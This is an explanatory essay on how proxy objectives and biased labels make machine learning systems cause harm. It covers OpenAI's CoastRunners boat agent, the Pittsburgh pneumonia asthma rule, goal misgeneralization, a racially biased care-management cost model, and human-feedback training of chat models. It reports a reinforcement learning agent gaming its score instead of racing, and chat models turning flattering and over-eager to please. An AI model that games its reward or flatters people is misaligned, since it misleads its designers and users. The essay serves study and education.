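# Good intentions and bad outcomes in machine learning: how proxy objectives and biased training data produce harmful behaviour

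## What happened in the boat race and the pneumonia study, and what links them?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer works out how to do a task from examples or trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer has written. Designers choose a quantity that a computer can calculate, and training adjusts the software to make that quantity as large or as small as possible. The software can cause harm even when everyone means well and the training succeeds, because the chosen quantity may not be what the designers wanted, or the data may describe conditions that will end as soon as people act on the software's output.

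Two cases have become stock examples. In 2016 the AI developer OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and the program circled for points instead of finishing the race. In the 1990s a research group based mainly in Pittsburgh trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one of them learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Retellings have introduced errors into both stories, and the two cases are less alike than they seem.

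### Learning to predict and learning to act

A *model* is a mathematical function, produced by training, that uses adjustable numbers called parameters to turn an input into an output. In the pneumonia study, the input was a description of a patient and the output was an estimated chance of death. Each item in the description (age, temperature, whether the patient has asthma) is a *feature*. The *training data* were the records of past patients. Each record included a *label*, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce. Here, the label was whether the patient died. Training uses the records to adjust the parameters so that the outputs move closer to the labels. The *objective* is the quantity that training increases or decreases, in this case the gap between outputs and labels.

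A model with enough parameters can fit its training records closely and still do badly on new patients. Researchers therefore keep some records back and test the model on these *held-out data* to see whether it has found regularities that extend beyond the cases it trained on. But the held-out data usually come from the same hospitals and the same years as the training data, and reflect the same habits among the doctors.

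Nobody has a list of correct answers for every moment of a boat race, so programs that play games are trained by another method. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a *reward*, a numerical score, for what happens. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward, and the objective is the total reward the agent can expect to collect.

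A predictive model learns from existing records, and its prediction for one patient does not affect the next record. An agent's actions, however, affect what it encounters and learns from next, so it can reach situations its designers never foresaw. If one of those situations yields a lot of reward, training will favour returning to it.

The contrast weakens when someone uses a predictive model to make decisions. The model's output then changes what happens to people, but its training did not account for those effects.

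The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of that goal.

### The boat

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would assume the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

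The assumption was fair for people, because someone who sets out to race will collect points by passing the targets along the way.

The agent's objective was its score, not finishing the race. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, and it timed each lap to arrive just as the targets reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Small rewards collected repeatedly can add up to more than a larger reward collected once, and the agent scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally. Its score was also on average 20 percent higher than those of human players.

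The boat race was a short demonstration. Clark and Amodei did not give the number of training runs or a table of point values, so the case shows that such behaviour can happen, but not how often. They called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a game, but worried about the general practice behind it. Designers often cannot capture exactly what they want an agent to do, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure.

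The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the boat race as *Incident 65* and rightly puts it under "Specification", the heading for behaviour that did not match the designers' true intentions. A second, machine-assigned classification on the same page, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", is misleading because the agent had no goal of its own that it preferred to OpenAI's. It was very good at maximising the score that OpenAI had given it.

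### The pneumonia study

The pneumonia study was part of a University of Pittsburgh project on cost-effective health care, which wanted to identify patients who could safely recover at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, imagined a doctor consulting the model when unsure whether to admit someone. The stated purpose was to save money, but patients could benefit too. Those with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home, and a hospital is dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system.

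The fullest contemporary account is *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, with 46 features for each patient. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days, and about 11 percent did. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of the records and used the other 4,352 for testing.

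All eight models performed well, and about equally. Of the roughly 30 percent of held-out patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5 percent had died. Across the range the researchers examined, the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point. The researchers calculated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from the other models would take between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the model it was compared with and on how many patients the models classified as safe.

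Most people know the pneumonia study through *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a paper on readable models published almost twenty years later. Rich Caruana, one of the original researchers, wrote it with new colleagues and opened it with the story of the study. According to the paper, the most accurate models were neural networks. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. Training sets the weights. Although the 1997 network was tiny by later standards, with eight units in its middle layer and roughly 600 weights, nobody could tell what it had learned by looking at its weights.

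Its main rival was logistic regression, a standard statistical method. If *p* is the chance of death and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the features, the method fits the equation

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each feature has its own weight *b*, so anyone can look up whether asthma raises the estimated risk (a positive weight) or lowers it (a negative weight).

Caruana and colleagues reported that on one dataset the network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who lived. A perfect model scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. The network therefore ranked about 86 out of 100 such pairs correctly, and logistic regression about 77.

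The neural network's lead over the more readable logistic regression was smaller than the well-known figures of 0.863 and 0.774 suggest. Those figures match the results of Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005). *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* used a different, smaller set of 2,287 patients, and counted severe complications and certain intensive care admissions as well as deaths. Its logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases but 0.774 with 1,601, a drop that Cooper and colleagues thought might be due to the way the model selected its variables. On the larger set of 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead at only about 0.02.

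One of the methods tested was a rule learner, a program that produces statements of the form "if the patient has these features, predict this outcome". It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. On one of the pneumonia datasets, it learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than the general population.

The rule accurately described the records, even though doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explained that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk is much higher. If doctors followed a model that rated these patients as low-risk and recommended sending them home, the patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their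 death rate.

That explanation is plausible and fits medical practice, but the group does not seem to have tested it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports it as the doctors' opinion at a project meeting, qualified with "probably". The doctors also suggested that asthmatics watch their breathing closely and seek help sooner. Neither account includes the number of asthmatics who went to intensive care. Every patient in the larger database was already in hospital, so admission alone cannot explain a difference there. The difference would have to come from the speed and intensity of treatment, unless doctors also admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia than they would have required of others, which the published accounts do not rule out.

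The project had planned a clinical trial, and the network was a strong candidate for it. The researchers instead chose models that people could inspect, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but somebody could find the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive, or to zero.

The researchers could have repaired the network too, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. They didn't because they worried that it might have learned other misleading patterns. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective, and no one would have known.

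### What the retellings get wrong

The team never used the network on patients, and no one was hurt. Looser versions of the story say that a hospital computer sent asthmatics home, which never happened.

No one saw the asthma rule inside the network either. The researchers inferred that it was there, arguing that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network had certainly found it too. Caruana later said he was "pretty sure" it had. This is still an inference, but a good one. The network trained on the same data as the rule learner and was better at extracting patterns from it. Logistic regression had also found the association, and so did a readable model that Caruana and his later colleagues trained on the old data in 2015.

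The papers from the 1990s document little of this famous story. Cooper and colleagues list asthma among their 46 features in the 1997 paper but do not report the asthma rule. Ambrosino and colleagues print two sample rules from the rule learner, one about young patients with enough oxygen in their blood and one about very low blood pressure. The asthma rule reached the public through Caruana's later recollections, which vary a little. An introduction to an interview with him in the North Carolina Medical Journal attributes the pattern to patients seeking care early and receiving high-quality care, and does not mention intensive care.

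The older papers show that the researchers already understood the problem in general terms. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote in 1995 that, because their data contained only hospital patients, any model trained on them had learned to predict the risk of dying *in hospital*. Two years later, Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption the plan depended on, that a patient with a very low chance of dying when treated in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying when treated at home. They called this assumption a pragmatic necessity and said the models would need a trial as decision aids before anyone relied on them. The assumption fails for the patients covered by the asthma rule, and the researchers needed a readable rule to see that.

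### The shared pattern, and where it stops

The two cases follow the same course. OpenAI wanted a boat that races well, and Pittsburgh wanted safe treatment at home for people who did not need a hospital. Both goals were sensible, but a computer can measure neither directly during training, so OpenAI used the game's score instead and the Pittsburgh group used deaths in hospital. The agent then beat human players on score, and the pneumonia models sorted held-out patients accurately. But the agent visibly failed at the intended goal, and the pneumonia network would probably have failed some of its patients if anyone had used it.

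Better engineering in the ordinary sense would have rescued neither project. The algorithms did their job.

The two cases differ in what was wrong with the substitute. The boat's reward measured the wrong quantity, because points for hitting targets had only seemed to go together with finishing the race. In the pneumonia study, death was the right outcome to worry about, and the hospitals had recorded it correctly. The problem was that patients had lived or died under an existing *treatment policy*, the established practice that decided who got which care. That policy gave asthmatics quick and intensive treatment, and the model was meant to change who got which care.

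Two questions bring out the difference, and anyone can ask them of a proposed system before training starts.

- **The perfect-score question:** would a perfect score on the objective be what was wanted?
- **The changed-practice question:** will the learned pattern still hold once the model's output changes what is done?

A boat with the best score that CoastRunners allows would still be circling in the lagoon, or in some better lagoon, so the answer to the perfect-score question is no. More training or a cleverer algorithm would therefore be wasted. The reward itself has to change, or people have to supplement it. Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course, and they thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The changed-practice question reveals no problem here,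 because the game stays the same however the boat behaves, and circling in the lagoon will keep earning points.

For the pneumonia models, the strict answer to the perfect-score question is no, because even a flawless forecast would predict death under the care each patient actually received, and the doctor at the admissions desk needs to know about death at home. Only an unusually suspicious reader would notice this, since a flawless forecast of which patients will die sounds desirable. The changed-practice question makes the difference obvious, because asthmatics will plainly not remain low-risk when the model's advice is to send them home.

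The same model can suit one use but not another. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict deaths in order to set prices and reserves. For the insurer, asthmatics with pneumonia really are less likely to die, and a model that has learned this will make better financial forecasts, as long as the insurer's prices do not affect who gets treated. In the interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, he claimed more broadly that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are statistically true in the data but wrong for the intended use. He gave no count to support this, so it is best read as an experienced practitioner's rule of thumb.

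Held-out data cannot settle the changed-practice question, because the held-out asthmatics got the same intensive care as those in the training set. Waiting to see whether the predictions stay accurate in use is not safe either. With the asthma rule, accuracy would have dropped, but only after some avoidable deaths. In other cases it would not drop at all. Suppose a model rates certain patients as unlikely to survive, their doctors withhold a demanding treatment on that advice, and the patients die. The prediction then looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) formally describes a set of models whose use harms a group of patients without reducing the models' predictive power. The paper also shows that if a model's predicted risks match the observed death rates both before and after doctors begin to use it, the model is useless for making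 decisions, because its introduction has changed nothing. So the changed-practice question has to cover what happens to the patients as well as whether the predictions stay accurate.

### Failures of other kinds

Many machine learning failures have little to do with either case. The most common is ordinary error, where a system does badly by its own standard. In the 1997 study, a typical model ranked about 435 held-out patients as the safest tenth, and at most two of them had died. Those deaths were prediction errors, which better features or a better algorithm might have avoided, whereas the asthma pattern counted as correct on the test. Similarly, more practice would help an agent that runs its boat aground because it has not yet learned to steer, but the agent in the lagoon was already past that stage.

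Misuse is a separate problem, in which someone deliberately uses a working system to cause harm. The remedies are controlling access and punishing abuse. Nobody at OpenAI or in Pittsburgh wanted the result they got. A well-meaning clinic that used the insurer's mortality model to decide admissions would not be misusing it in this sense either. Its mistake would be failing to ask whether the model's predictions would still hold once patients were treated differently.

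People most easily confuse the boat's failure with one in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. The standard experiment appears in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers trained an agent in a video game where it had to reach a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. But getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

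*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure as one where a system in a new situation still has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The definition covers any kind of learning, including reinforcement learning, but excludes systems that simply stop working competently in unfamiliar surroundings. The 2021 paper suggests that a system that stays competent may be more dangerous than one that doesn't, since it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

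The coin game and the boat race differ in whether a perfect score would be what the designers wanted. In the coin game, a perfect score on levels with the coin in many different places would be exactly what they wanted, so the fix is to vary the levels and keep the reward. Varying the race courses would do little to fix the boat's behaviour as long as some of them had a lagoon.

The coin experiment is closer to the pneumonia case. In both, a pattern held throughout training and broke afterwards, and the 2021 paper notes the resemblance to predictive models that rely on unreliable features. But the researchers broke the pattern in the coin experiment by moving the coin, whereas in the pneumonia case, following the model's advice about asthma patients would itself have broken the pattern.

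*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the boat's kind of fault *goal misspecification* and the coin's kind *goal misgeneralization*, and points out that a single system can have both. The designers specify the goal imperfectly, and the system then generalises badly from what they did specify. Likewise, a predictive model that guides decisions can have both a poorly chosen label and training records that will become outdated because the model is used. Both questions therefore need asking, even when the answer to one is good.

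## How does an intended goal turn into a proxy?

CoastRunners already kept score, so OpenAI did not have to invent a measure for its boat. Most projects start with only an aim, such as "find the patients who need extra help", which no dataset records directly. Somebody has to turn the aim into a quantity that a computer can predict or add up, a step data scientists call *problem formulation*. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives an example from lending, where a bank wants to know who is creditworthy but predicts who will miss a payment.

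An intended goal turns into a proxy in four steps. People first choose which decision the system should help with. That decision implies an *ideal target*, which is what a model should predict to support it, whether or not anyone has recorded it. People then look for quantities they can measure, and they pick one. In a predictive model, that quantity becomes the *actual target*, the variable that the labels record. For a learning agent, it becomes a few lines of code that compute the reward. In real projects, people go back and forth between these steps, and convenience influences each one.

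### A car-loan project that changed its question

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe one such project at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

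The business team first had to decide what a good lead was. Some members looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they decided to call a lead good for a dealer if that dealer would finance the person. This was a sensible ideal target, close to what the dealers were paying for.

The natural label was each dealer's past decisions, but few dealers shared them, and CarCorp had given them little reason to. Credit scores were the next best option. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without each person's consent, but it had bought or collected approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. These ranges had already improved its predictions of who could get a loan, so the team wondered whether machine learning could predict them for the remaining leads.

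The credit score ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped, so they were awkward to use as labels. Market research and conventional wisdom in the trade suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the analysts proposed a single cutoff at 500. This spared the data scientist most of the work of reconciling the ranges. The question "which dealer would lend to this person?" had become "is this person's credit score above 500?" Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies: the score stood for the dealer's decision, the decision stood for the person's ability to get a loan, and that ability stood for the quality of the lead.

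Each link had an advantage, usually that the data existed and cost little, but the links also changed who would gain. If CarCorp matched people to dealers, almost everyone would have some chance of reaching a lender. With a cut-off of 500, someone below it might never reach one, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was the fairer design. A model of dealers' past decisions would repeat any prejudice in them, and the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they would have overlooked. The staff never debated the question in these terms.

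The project failed because too many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff, and the models could sort them only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data did not help. The team could not tell whether commercial credit data would help without buying it, and decided not to. When the company halted the project, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another. He was judging the project by its latest proxy and did not mention lead quality. This is a single case, which the researchers picked because the changes were easy to see, though they report similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

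### Does the measure capture the concept?

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their vocabulary to machine learning. A *construct* is an abstraction such as social status, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need. An *operationalisation* is a rule for inferring the construct from things people can observe. An ideal target is usually a construct, and the actual target is an operationalisation of it.

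Every such rule contains assumptions. Anyone who uses income to measure social and economic status assumes that wealth and education add nothing, so an artist with a fortune and no salary ranks near the bottom. Income can also be measured wrongly. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which added up a claimant's pay over a month that began when they submitted the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose support as a result.

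A measure should be *reliable*, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. It should also be *valid*, meaning that it captures what its users think it captures. Validity comes in degrees, and they divide it into seven aspects. Four of them matter most here:

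- **Content validity:** does the measure cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else?
- **Convergent validity:** does it agree with other measures that researchers have already validated?
- **Discriminant validity:** does it vary with something it ought to be independent of, or only loosely related to?
- **Predictive validity:** does it predict other things that the construct should predict, apart from those built into the measure?

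The last of these differs from a test on held-out data, though the two are easy to confuse. A held-out test measures how well a model predicts the label it was trained to predict, using new cases. If the labels are systematically wrong, the held-out labels are wrong in the same way, and as Passi and Barocas point out, the test does not reveal the model's resulting mistakes.

Agreement with industry practice is also weaker evidence than it looks. COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all these tools would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people.

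### The care-management study

The best-documented case of a proxy going wrong is in American health care. Many health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

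The programme's intended goal is to help the patients who will benefit most. Nobody can observe a patient's benefit, because it is the difference between what happens with the programme and what would have happened without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and use need as a proxy for benefit. The data don't record need either, so the developers trained their models to predict the next year's medical spending as a proxy for need.

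Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders rarely get, and could link them to medical records. Their sample, from 2013 to 2015, included 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The tool used the previous year's insurance claims and left race out. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctor, who received background information and considered whether to enrol them.

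At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. So if the score was supposed to measure health, it meant different things for the two groups.

The score predicted cost well. Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 the following year, and White patients cost $4,995. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 for patients with the same specific conditions. An accurate prediction of spending therefore had to understate how ill Black patients were.

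Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad causes. One is the practical obstacles that come with poverty, such as difficulty getting transport or time off work. The other is how Black patients and their doctors interact, including bias and mistrust. The study does not measure how much each contributes.

Comparing only average costs or scores would have missed the problem. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), and their average score was slightly higher. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and their costs and scores were not high enough to reflect that difference.

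To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No retrained model in the study came near that share.

### The case for predicting cost

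Cost seemed a reasonable choice. One purpose of the programmes is to save money, and extra care might save the most for patients who are about to become very expensive. Insurance claims record spending accurately for every insured patient, whereas no single variable records health. Sicker people also cost more on average. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar models, and in 2016 the Society of Actuaries graded the ten most widely used ones, including this one, on how well they predicted cost.

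According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management mainly prevents the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on things like primary care and help at home. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) note more generally in *Ground(less) Truth* that enrolling a patient in treatment can raise costs and improve health at once. Even someone who cared only about savings would have done better to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

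Obermeyer and colleagues tried this with the hospital's data. They trained three models in the same way but with different labels, and tested each on a held-out third of the data. For each model, they looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
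|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models performed reasonably well by the usual measures. The model trained on total costs captured more of the spending, the model trained on chronic conditions captured more of the illness, and they were almost level on avoidable costs. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with one label as with another. A team that compared the models only on overall accuracy could have picked any of them without noticing this difference.

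The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so those with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses. If that affects Black patients more, the true gap in health is larger than the study found. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings are a useful second check, but they too exist only for patients who came in for care.

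Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band, at that band's actual enrolment rate, the Black share would have been 18.3 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues say doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their own test did not show that the difference was more than chance (P = 0.83). If the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, the share would have been 26.9 percent.

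The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing anything else in the model. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. The paper ends with plans to include such changes in a future version of the product, so it shows that a better label was available but not that any patient received different care.

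### Would standard validity tests have passed it?

In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (September 2026), Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues argued that the model would have passed a conventional test of construct validity or predictive validity, because cost would have counted as a good measure of how much care people use. They want reviewers to also ask, before running these tests, whether the construct is an ethically suitable target.

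Jacobs and Wallach had used the same case to argue nearly the opposite. They argued that cost lacks content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health. It lacks discriminant validity because the model selected few Black patients, fewer than one would expect given how much worse Black Americans' health is. It lacks predictive validity because Black and White patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy.

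The disagreement is mostly about which construct the evaluator chooses to test against. Cost measures use well but need poorly, and the programme was about need. An evaluator who tested against use would have tested the wrong construct, but that would not show a flaw in the theory of validity. Adebamowo and colleagues' claim is still plausible as a guess about what evaluators would have done. They ran no test, but the Society of Actuaries ran a conventional evaluation and used cost as its measure. Jacobs and Wallach applied their checks to a problem that somebody else had already found.

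Naming the right construct might not have been enough either, because predicted cost does correlate with illness across all patients. The failure appears only when Black and White patients with the same score are compared. In 2023, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* was still calling for someone to develop protocols for testing the validity of target variables.

### The same mismatch elsewhere

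*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use software like that in the care-management study, calls this problem *label choice bias*, meaning unfair or wrong results that arise because the actual target differs from the ideal one. It separates this from cases where the target is right but the model predicts it poorly for some groups. Pulse oximeters, for example, have the right target, the oxygen in a patient's blood, but estimate it less accurately for Black patients.

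The authors say that label choice bias was by far the more common problem in their work with dozens of organisations. They publish no count, and they may have been quick to see the problem because they had just discovered it. Still, their examples show how ordinary these substitutions are.

| Use | Ideal target | Actual target | How the two come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency, and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of care depending on race and insurance |
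| Scheduling clinic visits | A patient who chooses not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to getting there |
| Predicting the onset of disease | New disease | A diagnosis code in an insurance transaction | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the insurance |
| Grading knee X-rays | Severity of arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss some causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

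For triage, the authors also asked emergency doctors and nurses at a large academic medical centre which conditions they would least want to miss, then looked for these in the records. The existing triage index caught these conditions more often in White patients than in Black patients. Adebamowo and colleagues cite a study of knee pain that trained a model on the pain patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. The model's measure of severity accounted for much more of the racial difference in pain than the grade did.

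The general idea is older than machine learning. The management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* describes organisations that reward one thing but want another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward published research. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who also worked on the care-management study, adapted the title for their 2021 paper *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Kerr's problem requires people to respond to the reward, as when a professor neglects her students to write papers, whereas a predictive model can go wrong without anyone responding to it, because its label is not the outcome that matters.

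### Why more information can make it worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that giving a model more information about each person does not always help when the label is a proxy. A team that suspects its label therefore can't count on extra features to make up for it, despite the usual advice that they can only help because training will ignore the useless ones.

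Their main example is a model that predicts new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there make more arrests for the same behaviour, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes and may be less likely to commit another, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly raise its estimate of that person's chance of arrest, which makes the estimate a worse measure of their chance of committing a crime.

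Suppose two people have equal records, but one lives in the heavily policed area. Living there raises that person's chance of rearrest by 10 percentage points and lowers their chance of committing a new crime by 2. A model that uses the neighbourhood estimates that their risk of committing a new crime is 10 points higher than the other person's, when it is actually 2 points lower, so the model is off by 12 points. A model without that feature estimates no difference and is off by 2 points.

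In general terms, let *Y* be the true outcome, *X* the features already in the model, *Z* the extra feature, and *Ŷ* the prediction of the proxy that uses both *X* and *Z*. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

E[Var(*Ŷ* | *X*)] − 2 E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

The first term measures how much *Z* changes the predictions among people who are otherwise alike. It is never negative, so by itself it adds error. The second term depends on the covariance between those changes and the true outcome, and it reduces error only if the two tend to move in the same direction. If the covariance is zero or negative, the extra feature cannot help. When the prediction is linear in *Z*, this gives the paper's rule, which is to leave out a feature if, given the other features, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. The rule is cautious,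 because a feature can add error even when the signs match. In the invented example, a true difference of +2 would still leave the larger model off by 8 and the smaller one off by 2.

The result holds even with unlimited data, so it is not overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of a small sample. But it depends on how the proxy differs from the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label is the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to any feature, adding features helps, in line with the usual advice.

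They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 features and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had, and selected more Black patients. This qualifies the advice in the *Playbook*, which tells organisations to focus on the target and says that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever features it uses. Changing the label is still the better repair where possible, but the choice of features affects how much harm a bad label causes.

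Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which the team usually lacks. The team can calculate the correlation between a feature and the proxy from its data. To estimate the feature's correlation with the true outcome, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample or simulating it under a range of assumptions. They ran such simulations with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, and whether including the neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on what they assumed about its link with crime.

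### Approval as a proxy

The chat models that millions of people now use are trained with a proxy of this sort. Their developers want replies that are useful, true and harmless, but nobody can write a formula for that. In a widely used method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people read two replies to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The developers then train the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward is therefore a prediction of what a rater would prefer, which is itself a proxy for what would be good for the user.

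Comparing replies is fairly quick and works for almost any subject, and people can recognise a good reply that they could not have written. The method also works well for catching failures that anyone can see, like the boat circling in its lagoon.

A rater who does not know the answer to a medical question may be unable to tell a confident reply from a correct one, and may prefer the confident one. Agreement and flattery can also win approval without helping anyone. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model had become too eager to please. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, approval would then have poor discriminant validity, because it rises with things that have little to do with the quality of the reply.

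Replacing the human raters with another language model makes the comparisons cheaper but doesn't settle whether they are valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges in this way. For mathematics and programming, developers can avoid much of the problem by rewarding answers that a computer can check. A computer can't check advice on a job or a marriage in the same way. In the hospital study, chronic conditions provided a second measure that was close enough to the goal to show where the first one failed, but it is hard to say what could do the same for advice.

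## Why can pursuing a proxy harder make the result worse?

A loose proxy can still be useful. Predicted cost did help identify many patients who were ill, and human raters do weed out plainly bad replies. But the harder a system pushes to raise the proxy, the greater the danger, because a stronger search finds more ways to raise it, and some of them don't help the intended goal or even harm it. The boat race shows this with simple arithmetic.

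### The boat in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an episode of the game lasts three minutes and each target is worth 100 points. A boat that completes the course hits 20 targets on the way and earns 2,000 points. A boat in the lagoon hits three targets per lap and has time for eight laps, so it earns 2,400.

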